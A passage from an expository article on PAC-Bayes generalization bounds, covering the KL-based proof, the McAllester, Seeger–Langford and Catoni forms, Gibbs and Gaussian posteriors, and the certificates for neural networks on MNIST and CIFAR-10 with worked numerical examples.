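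The proof fails because one step fixes the trained model and then treats the images in each region as fresh, independent draws. This is valid only for a model chosen without using the sample, and for such a model Hoeffding's inequality already gives a margin of 0.11 percentage points on 1.28 million images. The percentages for the 30 networks are therefore not proven upper bounds on their error, even though they are all above the measured test errors.

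## How does PAC-Bayes turn a prior and a posterior into a guarantee?

A valid bound for a trained model has to allow for the fact that training used the sample to choose it. PAC-Bayes does this by comparing two probability distributions over models. Someone fixes the *prior* $P$ without using the sample. The *posterior* $Q$ can be any distribution, chosen after seeing the sample by any method. The theorem limits the average population risk of models drawn from $Q$, and the margin depends on how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. The measure of that distance is the KL divergence,

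$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0 if the two distributions are the same. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region that has prior probability $p$, it is $\ln(1/p)$.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but the guarantee does not depend on Bayesian assumptions. The prior does not have to express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound still holds but is loose.

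PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for the kind of guarantee Valiant introduced. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, gave the first such guarantee for a Bayesian method. It used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of models with no training errors, and it still depended on the number of dimensions, as Shawe-Taylor recalls in the slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, replaced volume with prior probability. According to the paper's 1999 journal version, the aim was to let the prior carry information about the problem while keeping a guarantee for every i.i.d. source of data. McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) then gave the bound for arbitrary posteriors, which includes the KL divergence.

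### The proof

Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R_S(Q)$ for the population and empirical risk averaged over models drawn from $Q$. The version of the proof that Alquier presents, which goes back to Olivier Catoni, starts from the same inequality as the held-out bound. For one model $h$ fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and any $\lambda>0$, Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\mathbb E_S\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/8n}.$$

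This holds for every $h$, so it also holds on average over models drawn from the prior. Now swap the two averages:

$$\mathbb E_S\left[Z_S\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/8n},\qquad\text{where}\quad Z_S=\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\right].$$

The swap requires the prior to be independent of the sample. Suppose the prior were chosen after seeing the sample and put all its weight on a lookup table that stores every training example. If that table has a generalization gap of 0.9 for every sample, $Z_S$ would always be $e^{0.9\lambda}$, which is above the limit for every $\lambda$ below $7.2n$. A posterior equal to this prior would have a KL divergence of 0 from it, so the theorem would wrongly guarantee a near-perfect result for a useless model.

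The next step carries the statement over from the prior to the posterior. For any function $\varphi$ of the model and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right].$$

This is the change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. Reweighting the prior by $e^{\varphi}$ and rescaling it to a total probability of 1 gives a new distribution. The KL divergence from $Q$ to this distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal when $Q$ is the reweighted prior.

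A simpler case illustrates the inequality. If a set of models has prior probability one in a million, a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is at most 2 nats can give that set a probability of at most about 18%. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) shows that a limit of this type is the best possible for a single event, and derives similar limits from many divergences other than KL.

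Applying the inequality with $\varphi(h)=\lambda(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))$ gives, for every sample and every $Q$,

$$\lambda\left(R(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)\right)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln Z_S.$$

Only $Z_S$ remains to be controlled. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds its limit by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Dividing by $\lambda$ then gives the *linear bound*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $Q$ at once,

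$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

It holds for all posteriors together because $Z_S$ involves the prior and the sample but not $Q$. If the sample is one on which $Z_S$ is small, no choice of posterior can break the bound. One may therefore train in twenty different ways and report the lowest certificate, without a union bound over the attempts. (Taking an average over samples in place of Markov's inequality leads to the average-case bounds of information theory.)

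If the prior is uniform over a finite class of $M$ models and the posterior is concentrated on one of them, the KL divergence is $\ln M$. With $\lambda=\sqrt{8n\ln(M/\delta)}$, the linear bound is exactly the union bound for a finite class. PAC-Bayes extends that argument to infinite classes and unequal weights.

The prior must be independent of the sample, but it can depend on the distribution the sample came from. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, rely on this distinction when they build a prior around a pretrained model, which already contains much knowledge about language. Catoni made the prior depend directly on the distribution by weighting each model by $e^{-\beta R(h)}$, so that models with low *population* risk get the most weight. Nobody can compute this prior, but it is valid, and Catoni bounded the KL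 divergence from it using the empirical risk.

### Three forms of the bound

The best $\lambda$ in the linear bound depends on the KL divergence and hence on the sample, but the proof requires $\lambda$ to be chosen before seeing the sample. One remedy is to take a union bound over a grid of $\lambda$ values. Langford and Caruana used powers of $e$ between 1 and $n$. For 60,000 examples, this grid has 12 values and adds $\ln 12$, or about 2.5 nats, to the bound's complexity term.

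Another remedy is to compare the two risks in a way that needs no $\lambda$. Let

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probability $q$ and $p$. The proof goes through as before with $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))$ in place of $\lambda(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))$, as long as its exponential also has a small average for a fixed model.

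For the 0–1 loss this average is easy to work out. A fixed model with population risk $p$ makes $k$ errors with probability $\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying by $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|p)}$ cancels every $p$, and the average becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\left(\frac kn\right)^k\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is itself a probability, that of $k$ errors when the true error rate is $k/n$. The sum is therefore at most $n+1$. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, sharpens this to $2\sqrt n$ for $n\ge8$ and extends it to all losses between 0 and 1. Since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, its value at the averaged risks is no larger than its average over models, and the result is

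$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is the Seeger–Langford bound with Maurer's constant. The certificate is the largest $R(Q)$ that satisfies the bound, computed by bisection. Maurer calls the improvement over earlier versions "not spectacular", though at $n=10{,}000$ it lowers the failure probability from 1/100 to less than 1/10,000 for the same certificate. The average above is at least $\sqrt n$, so removing the logarithm altogether would require a different kind of proof, if it is possible.

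McAllester's form follows from Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$:

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It is easier to read and never tighter. How much does it lose? Take $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, $\delta=0.05$ and an empirical risk of 0.03. The logarithm is 9.19, so the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound is $5009.19/60{,}000=0.0835$. McAllester's form gives

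$$0.03+\sqrt{0.0835/2}=0.03+0.204=0.234.$$

For the binary-KL form, $p=0.154$ gives $\mathrm{kl}(0.03\|0.154)=0.0836$, just over the limit, so the certificate is 0.154 to three decimals. The margin shrinks from 20.4 points to 12.4 with the same model, data and prior. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the empirical risk.

| Empirical risk | McAllester's form | Binary-KL inversion |
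| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| 0.03 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| 0.10 | 0.304 | 0.263 |
| 0.40 | 0.604 | 0.603 |

The gain is largest at low risk because error counts vary less there, a fact that local Rademacher complexity also uses. McAllester's form always assumes the variation at an error rate of one half, where it is greatest. The binary KL divergence adjusts to the actual error rate, since it is about $(p-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$ for nearby values. With no training errors, the certificate is $1-e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. This case matters most for large networks because they often fit their training data almost perfectly.

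Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, give an explicit formula that shows both rates,

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+c+\sqrt{2\hat R_S(Q)\,c}.$$

In the example it gives 0.184. An older formula by Tolstikhin and Seldin, with $2c$ in place of $c$, gives 0.268, which is looser than McAllester's bound. Explicit formulas help show what determines a bound's size, but there is little reason to use one for the final certificate.

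Catoni's 2007 bound brings $\lambda$ back. For each $\lambda$ fixed in advance,

$$R(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\right].$$

In the example the best choice is about $\lambda=1.77n$, which gives 0.154 again. A poor guess loosens the bound, to 0.170 at $\lambda=n$ and 0.870 at $\lambda=n/10$.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove the need to guess. They show that Catoni's inequality holds for all $\lambda$ at once if one replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(\xi(n)/\delta)$, where $\xi(n)$ is at most $2+\sqrt{2n}$. The reason is that, for $p\ge q$,

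$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=\sup_{\alpha>0}\left\{-\alpha q-\ln\left(1-p(1-e^{-\alpha})\right)\right\}.$$

Bounding the supremum is the same as bounding the expression by the same limit for every $\alpha$, and each of those conditions is Catoni's inequality with $\lambda=n\alpha$. Minimizing over $\lambda$ therefore gives exactly the Seeger–Langford value, provided both bounds use the same logarithmic term. Lamb and colleagues use the all-$\lambda$ version for this reason. Choosing $\lambda$ afterwards adds about 6 nats in the example, which is negligible next to 5,000.

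The proof works for any convex function of the two risks, but Alquier reports that, apart from the logarithmic term, none seems to give a tighter bound on average than the binary KL divergence.

### The posterior that minimizes the bound

Since the linear bound holds for every posterior, one can ask which posterior makes it smallest. With $\lambda$ fixed, this means minimizing

$$\hat R_S(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\lambda}.$$

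Apply the change-of-measure inequality with $\varphi(h)=-\lambda\hat R_S(h)$. It puts a floor under this expression, and equality holds only for the prior reweighted by $e^{\varphi}$, that is, for

$$Q_\lambda(h)=\frac{P(h)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R_S(h)}}{\mathbb E_{h'\sim P}\left[e^{-\lambda\hat R_S(h')}\right]}.$$

This is the *Gibbs posterior*, named after a distribution in statistical physics where $\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. It equals the prior at $\lambda=0$ and concentrates on the models with the fewest training errors as $\lambda$ grows. In the worked example, the linear bound is smallest when $\lambda$ is about 49,000. At that value, each extra training error multiplies a model's weight by $e^{-49{,}000/60{,}000}$, or about 0.44.

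If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda=n$, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The PAC-Bayes derivation does not assume that the prior or the likelihood is correct, but the log-likelihood is usually unbounded, in which case the theorem above does not apply. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) also finds that the optimal posterior is a Gibbs distribution, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show the same for the all-$\lambda$ bound. For that bound, one can alternate between updating $Q$ and $\lambda$, but the problem is not convex in $\lambda$, so the procedure may miss the best value.

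A poorly chosen $\lambda$ is more harmful here than in a bound for a model trained in some other way. As Alquier notes, it changes the posterior itself, so it can worsen the predictions as well as the bound.

### Gaussian posteriors and flat minima

Sampling from the Gibbs posterior of a large network is rarely practical. The usual substitute is a Gaussian: train the network to weights $w$, then add independent noise of standard deviation $s$ to each of its $d$ weights. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at $w_0$ (the random initial weights, say) with standard deviation $\sigma$. At weights $\theta$, the log of the ratio of the two densities is

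$$d\ln\frac\sigma s-\frac{\|\theta-w\|^2}{2s^2}+\frac{\|\theta-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under the posterior, $\|\theta-w\|^2$ has mean $ds^2$ and $\|\theta-w_0\|^2$ has mean $\|w-w_0\|^2+ds^2$. Averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac d2\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right].$$

The first term grows with the distance the weights have moved, and the second penalizes precision, vanishing when $s=\sigma$. Noise one-tenth as large as the prior's adds 1.8 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats for a network with a million weights. To keep the total within 5,000 nats, that network would need an $s$ of at least 93% of $\sigma$, even if its weights had not moved at all.

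However, the noise can differ from weight to weight. If only 2,000 weights need the tenfold precision and the rest keep the prior's distribution, the added precision contributes about 3,600 nats to the KL divergence. The number of weights alone therefore does not determine whether a PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous.

How much noise can a network tolerate? Suppose that near $w$ the empirical risk rises like $\tfrac12a_ju^2$ when the weights move a distance $u$ in direction $j$, so that $a_j$ is the curvature. Noise with standard deviation $s_j$ raises the average risk by $\tfrac12a_js_j^2$. Minimizing the linear bound over $s_j$ gives

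$$\frac1{s_j^2}=\frac1{\sigma^2}+\lambda a_j,$$

and the cost of that direction, counting both the KL divergence and $\lambda$ times the rise in risk, is $\tfrac12\ln(1+\lambda a_j\sigma^2)$ nats, plus the charge for distance. With $\lambda=49{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a direction of curvature 1 costs 3.1 nats and one of curvature $10^{-5}$ costs 0.002. A million directions of the flatter kind cost about as much as 800 of the steeper kind.

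For this reason PAC-Bayes bounds favour *flat minima*, solutions where the training error stays low over a wide region of weights. According to Alquier, a crucial reason the bounds can work for networks is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to end up in flat minima.

Flatness here is always relative to the prior. Multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction the same but greatly changes the curvature. It also changes the bound, because the prior's scale stays fixed. The theorem therefore does not prove that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones in every sense of "flat".

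### From an average to a single predictor

The theorem covers the *Gibbs classifier*, which draws a new model from $Q$ for every prediction. This classifier is rarely deployed. The alternatives are to let the models vote or to pick one of them, but the guarantee does not automatically apply to either.

For the majority vote, the standard conversion doubles the bound. If the vote is wrong on an example, classifiers holding at least half the posterior's weight are wrong on it, so the Gibbs classifier errs there with probability at least one half. The vote's error rate is therefore at most $2R(Q)$. In the worked example, the bound rises from 0.154 to 0.308, even though voting usually reduces errors.

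The doubling can be badly misleading, as Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, point out. Suppose that on every example 49% of the voters are wrong. The vote never errs, but the conversion gives a limit of 0.98. What it misses is whether the voters make the same mistakes. Germain and colleagues therefore bring in the expected disagreement $d_Q$, the probability that two models drawn from $Q$ give different answers to a two-class problem. If $R(Q)<1/2$, Chebyshev's inequality in its one-sided form limits the vote's error rate to

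$$1-\frac{(1-2R(Q))^2}{1-2d_Q}.$$

With $R(Q)=0.154$ and a disagreement of 0.25, this bound is 0.042. With a disagreement of only 0.10 it is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.308 obtained by doubling $R(Q)$. A certificate also needs a lower bound on $d_Q$, and unlabelled data can help to supply one because disagreement does not depend on the labels.

If the loss is convex in the prediction, as the squared error is, the model that averages the predictions over $Q$ has a risk of at most $R(Q)$ by Jensen's inequality, so the conversion does not weaken the bound.

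Alquier derives a bound for a single model drawn from the posterior. It replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of the log density ratio $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over the posterior, with the log ratio for the drawn model. In high dimensions the two are close. For the million-weight posterior above with $s=0.93\sigma$ and the same mean as the prior, the log ratio has a mean of 5,020 nats and a standard deviation of about 96, so its variation barely affects the margin.

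A single-draw bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization Bounds* that its probability is over the sample and the draw together, so the bound applies to one particular rule for turning samples into posteriors. Someone who draws ten models and keeps the best has to account for the selection with a union bound.

The drawn network is also a noisy copy of the trained one. To bound the risk of the trained weights $w$, one could add a term for how fast the loss can change. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between weights, then $R(w)\le R(Q)+Ls\sqrt d$. With $L=1$, $s=0.01$ and a million weights, the extra term is 10, so this bound is useless for large networks without much finer information about the loss.

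Putting the whole posterior on one model fails under a Gaussian prior because the KL divergence is infinite. It works when the prior is over a countable set of models. The divergence is then $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of the chosen model $h$, and the prior can assign a large probability to a model with a short description. Lamb and colleagues choose this option because their users deploy a single fixed model and drawing a new one for each prediction would add delay. They accept that an optimized random posterior might give a tighter guarantee.

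### Losses without an upper limit

The proof uses the assumption that the loss lies between 0 and 1 only to bound the exponential average for a fixed model. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a model has a loss of a million on one example in a million and 0 on the rest, its population risk is 1, but there is a 94% chance that its loss is 0 on every example in a sample of 60,000.

The mildest replacement is to assume that the loss is *subgaussian*, meaning that it strays from its mean no more than a Gaussian with some variance $v$ would. In that case $\lambda^2v/2n$ takes the place of $\lambda^2/8n$. Choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the data remains a trap. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, citing a 2021 remark by Banerjee and Montúfar, note that two published bounds for subgaussian losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi, had optimized $\lambda$ without paying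 for it; Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues instead split the possible outcomes according to the size of the KL divergence and take a union bound over the pieces. As long as the divergence is at most $n$, this gives

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{2v\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(en/\delta)\right)}{n}}.$$

With $v=1$ and the other numbers from the worked example, the margin is 0.41. The same technique yields a bound that requires only a finite second moment, so it covers losses with much heavier tails. Both guarantees now depend on a property of the loss under the unknown distribution, and we cannot confirm that property from the sample.

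## How did PAC-Bayes bounds become informative for neural networks?

PAC-Bayes bounds took their modern form in the early 2000s, when Langford and Caruana used one to bound the error of a neural network with two hidden units. After training, they tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about a percentage point, and set the posterior's noise accordingly. This method fails for large networks because almost any single weight can move far without affecting the error, but moving many together may ruin the predictions. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) instead chose the noise by minimizing the bound itself with gradient descent. To their knowledge, this gave the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

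### Training on the bound

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, so guessing has an error of 50%. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 images in the ordinary way, starting from random weights $w_0$. A second optimization then started from each trained network. Its posterior $Q$ is a Gaussian with mean $w$ and a separate variance for every weight. The prior $P$ is a Gaussian with mean $w_0$ and one variance $\lambda$ for all weights. Gradient descent adjusts $w$, the posterior's variances and $\lambda$ to minimize McAllester's form of the bound,

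$$\tilde R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\text{confidence terms}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $\tilde R_S$ is the training loss with the logistic loss replacing the 0–1 loss, because the gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere. Each of the 200,000 steps draws one noisy copy of the network and computes the gradient at that copy. Since $\lambda$ depends on the sample, Dziugaite and Roy take a union bound over a fine grid of $\lambda$ values, which adds only about 12 nats.

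The certificate itself uses the 0–1 loss and the binary-KL inversion. The posterior's average training error has no exact formula, so Dziugaite and Roy estimate it from 150,000 random draws and add a margin for sampling error. The resulting bound holds with 96.5% confidence. For the network with one layer of 600 hidden units, the KL divergence is 5,144 nats and the certified error bound is 16.1%. McAllester's form of the bound would give 24.5%.

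All errors in the table are percentages. "Noisy" refers to the Gibbs classifier.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Trained network: training / test | Noisy network: training / test | KL (nats) | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.1 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| 1200 | 943,000 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 | 5,977 | 17.9 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 2.7 / 3.4 | 5,791 | 17.0 |
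| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.0 / 1.6 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 6,534 | 18.6 |
| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 2.7 / 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7 / 50.8 | 11.2 / 50.3 | 201,131 | vacuous |

The certificates are about five or six times the noisy networks' test errors, but far below 50%. The largest network has five times as many parameters as the first, but its certificate is only 6.2 percentage points higher. The best known upper bounds on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million.

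In the control run, the network fits random labels, but its weights have to move so far from their starting point, and be so precise, that the square-root term alone is 1.35. Binary-KL inversion would give 0.99. The bound therefore separates true labels from random ones for the same architecture, which a bound based on capacity cannot do. The optimizer didn't find the best posterior here, since keeping the posterior equal to the prior would have given a KL divergence of zero and a certificate close to 50%.

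The guarantee covers the noisy network, not the original one. When the network was trained on true labels, however, the original weights lay well within the noise. They were closer to the posterior's centre than any of 10,000 random draws, with distance measured relative to the noise in each weight. This supports the experiment's hypothesis that ordinary training ends in flat minima.

### Distance from the prior

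Almost all of the difference between 16.1% and 3.4% is due to the KL divergence. If the divergence were zero, the certificate for the same training error of 2.8% would be about 3.3%.

The bound therefore depends heavily on where the prior is centred, and centring it at the initial weights instead of at zero improved the bound greatly. In the smallest one-layer network, the squares of the 471,000 random initial weights sum to about 580. At the prior variance from which the optimization started, $e^{-6}$, a prior centred at zero would make those weights add about 118,000 nats to the KL divergence before any training. A wider prior would reduce this amount but penalize precise weights more. Centring the prior at the initial weights is valid because they are random and independent of the sample.

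They also contain no information about digits. Choosing a better prior requires predicting the weights that training will reach, which takes knowledge of the data. There are three legitimate ways to use the data in choosing the prior.

The simplest way to choose a prior using data is to split the sample. One trains the prior's centre on $m$ of the $n$ examples and computes the bound on the other $n-m$. The theorem applies because the prior is independent of the examples used in the bound. The posterior may still use all $n$ examples, because the theorem holds for every posterior. But the empirical risk must be computed on the remaining $n-m$ examples, and $n-m$ replaces $n$ in the divisor of the KL divergence.

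The prior can also depend on the whole sample, but only slightly. A procedure is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if replacing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Replacing all $n$ examples one after another therefore changes it by a factor of at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$. A sample that breaks the bound is thus at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be with an independent prior, and adding $n\varepsilon$ nats to the complexity term compensates for this. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper correction of this kind and chose the prior with a noisy form of gradient descent. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training, so finite runs do not strictly have it. The bounds were also loose.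 On ten-class MNIST, the tightest was 21% for a classifier with 12% test error, and the bound for a classifier with 6% test error was 65%.

The last way uses Catoni's prior, which weights each model by $e^{-\tau R(h)}$, together with the Gibbs posterior for the same $\tau$ and the same starting distribution. Writing out the KL divergence and applying Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\tau\left[\big(R(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)\big)-\big(R(P)-\hat R_S(P)\big)\right].$$

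The right-hand side contains only generalization gaps, which the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds in terms of the KL divergence. Solving the two inequalities together gives a bound of order $\tau^2/n$, plus a smaller term, regardless of the number of weights. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor developed bounds of this type. They work for small $\tau$, but fitting the training data well requires a large $\tau$. For the two classifiers just mentioned, their bound gives 26% and 100%.

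### When a data-trained prior beats the best fixed one

*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a prior trained on part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the ideal prior that does not depend on the sample. For a given training method, this ideal, called the *oracle prior*, is the posterior averaged over all the samples one might have drawn. It minimizes the average KL divergence from posterior to prior, and the minimum equals the mutual information $I(W;S)$ between the learned weights $W$ and the sample $S$.

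Let $S_J$ be the $m$ examples set aside for the prior. The best prior given these examples has an average KL divergence of $I(W;S|S_J)$, the information that the weights contain about the rest. For the linear bound with its trade-off parameter at the middle value, the average certificate improves exactly when

$$\frac{I(W;S)}n-\frac{I(W;S|S_J)}{n-m}\ \ge\ b+\frac{m\ln(1/\delta)}{n(n-m)},$$

where $b$ is how much higher the training error is, on average, on the remaining examples than on the whole sample. By the chain rule for information, the left side is positive only if $I(W;S_J)/m$ exceeds $I(W;S)/n$. In other words, the examples set aside must have more than their share of influence on the weights. If every example contributed equally, splitting would gain nothing.

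Dziugaite and colleagues construct a case where letting the prior depend on some of the data tightens the bound a great deal. A linear classifier makes one pass through 100 examples with 1,000 noisy coordinates, using step size $1/t$ at example $t$. The first 24 examples account for 98% of the sum of squared step sizes, and therefore for nearly all the noise the weights pick up from the data. The average bound is above 1 with the oracle prior, but at most about 0.15 with the best prior given those 24 examples.

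Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They ran gradient descent on a whole training set and, separately, on only the first fraction $\alpha$ of it, with the same initial weights and data order. They centred the prior on the weights from the partial run and the posterior on the weights from the full run. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection with pictures of clothing), all three combinations of network and data had their best certificates at some $\alpha$ above zero. The best on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier published bound, which relied on compressing the network. They also completed the partial run with fresh data to approximate the oracle's knowledge of the distribution. By $\alpha=0.4$, this no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

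The certificates got worse as training continued. Driving the training error lower moved the weights in ways that the early examples did not predict. This makes the certificates less useful for explaining networks that fit their training data perfectly.

### How tight the certificates became

When the aim is only a good certified classifier, one can combine both ideas: train the prior on part of the data, then minimize the bound from there. With $c$ again standing for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues minimize

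$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde R_S(Q)+c/2}+\sqrt{c/2}\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde R_S$ is now a rescaled cross-entropy loss. This limit is tighter than McAllester's whenever the population risk is below one quarter. The next table gives their results in percent for ten-class problems. Its last column is the simple alternative: a held-out bound, at the same 96.5% confidence, for the network at the prior's centre, assuming that its error on the reserved training images equals its test error.

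| Data and network | Prior's centre | Test error at prior's centre | Test error of posterior | Certificate | Held-out bound for prior's centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | Random weights | 87.92 | 9.21 | 31.55 | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | Trained on 50% | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.79 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random weights | 94.78 | 5.13 | 21.65 | – |
| MNIST, convolutional | Trained on 50% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
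| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 50% | 16.88 | 16.68 | 21.74 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 70% | 14.90 | 14.63 | 18.06 | 15.7 |

Minimizing the bound with a random prior also makes the classifier less accurate. The fully connected network has a test error of 1.5% after ordinary training but 9.2% after minimizing the bound, because the KL term keeps the weights near their initial values. Multiplying the KL term by 0.1 during training lowers the test error to 2.9% but raises the certified upper bound on the error to 55%.

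Dziugaite and colleagues obtained similar certificates for this architecture, 30.3% for a random prior and 3.1% for a prior trained on 70% of the data. They could not reproduce the 2.3% that a 2019 preprint by Rivasplata and others reported for a random prior. The later figure of 31.55%, from a team that includes Rivasplata, agrees with their 30.3%. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues used a ResNet-20 that reaches 16% error with ordinary training, and obtained a certificate of about 23% for a posterior with 20% error.

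The certificates for data-trained priors in the table appear to be slightly too low, though all remain informative after correction. The divisor should exclude the examples that trained the prior, but the published figures match the formula only if it includes all 60,000 or 50,000 examples. The lowest CIFAR-10 certificate that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues publish, obtained with McAllester's objective, is 16.67%, for a posterior with 15.48% training error. If the divisor were the 15,000 examples not used to train the prior, the confidence term alone would bring the certificate to 16.8%, even at a KL divergence of zero. If the published KL figures have the same divisor, correcting it raises the convolutional network's certificate on MNIST from 1.55% to about 1.7%, and the one in the last row from 18.06% to about 20.6%.

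### Is it a held-out bound in disguise?

One objection to a data-trained prior is that nearly all the learning takes place before the bound is applied. In the MNIST rows of the table, the prior's centre already has the same test error as the final posterior, and for the convolutional network the posterior moved only a few nats from the prior. The remaining examples then do little more than check a finished classifier, as a test set would.

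The results support the objection. In every row with a trained prior, the held-out bound is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate, and the posterior's test error is at most 0.3 points better than that of the prior's centre. The posterior learns more on CIFAR-10 with a shallower network and a different objective, which reduces the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But the certificate there is 37.3%, because the bound increases as the posterior moves further from the prior.

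Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the posterior depends on the entire sample, whereas a held-out bound applies to a model trained without the held-out part. They also consider a held-out bound useless for understanding generalization, since it shows that a classifier generalizes but not why. They concede that someone who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and keep a small part for testing.

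The reply is strongest for their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, where the posterior is centred on weights that training had already produced from all the data. A small KL divergence then shows that, after training on the early examples, the remaining examples hardly change the weights, which is a form of stability. It doesn't explain why the early examples led to good weights, because the bound accounts for that by measuring the error on the remaining examples, as a test set would.

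Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 convolutional networks with different settings on a tenth of MNIST. Networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so they could choose settings by certificate, without a validation set. A union bound keeps the certificate valid after this choice, and even 42 million settings would add only 18 nats to the bound's complexity term.

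### Different weights, same function

A KL divergence between distributions over weights can also be too large because it distinguishes networks that make identical predictions. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the distance from the prior but not the function. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 10 and one outgoing weight of 0.1, and the prior is centred at zero with variance 1. The distance term in the KL divergence is $(10^2+0.1^2)/2$, or about 50 nats. Rescaling both weights to 1 reduces it to 1 nat.

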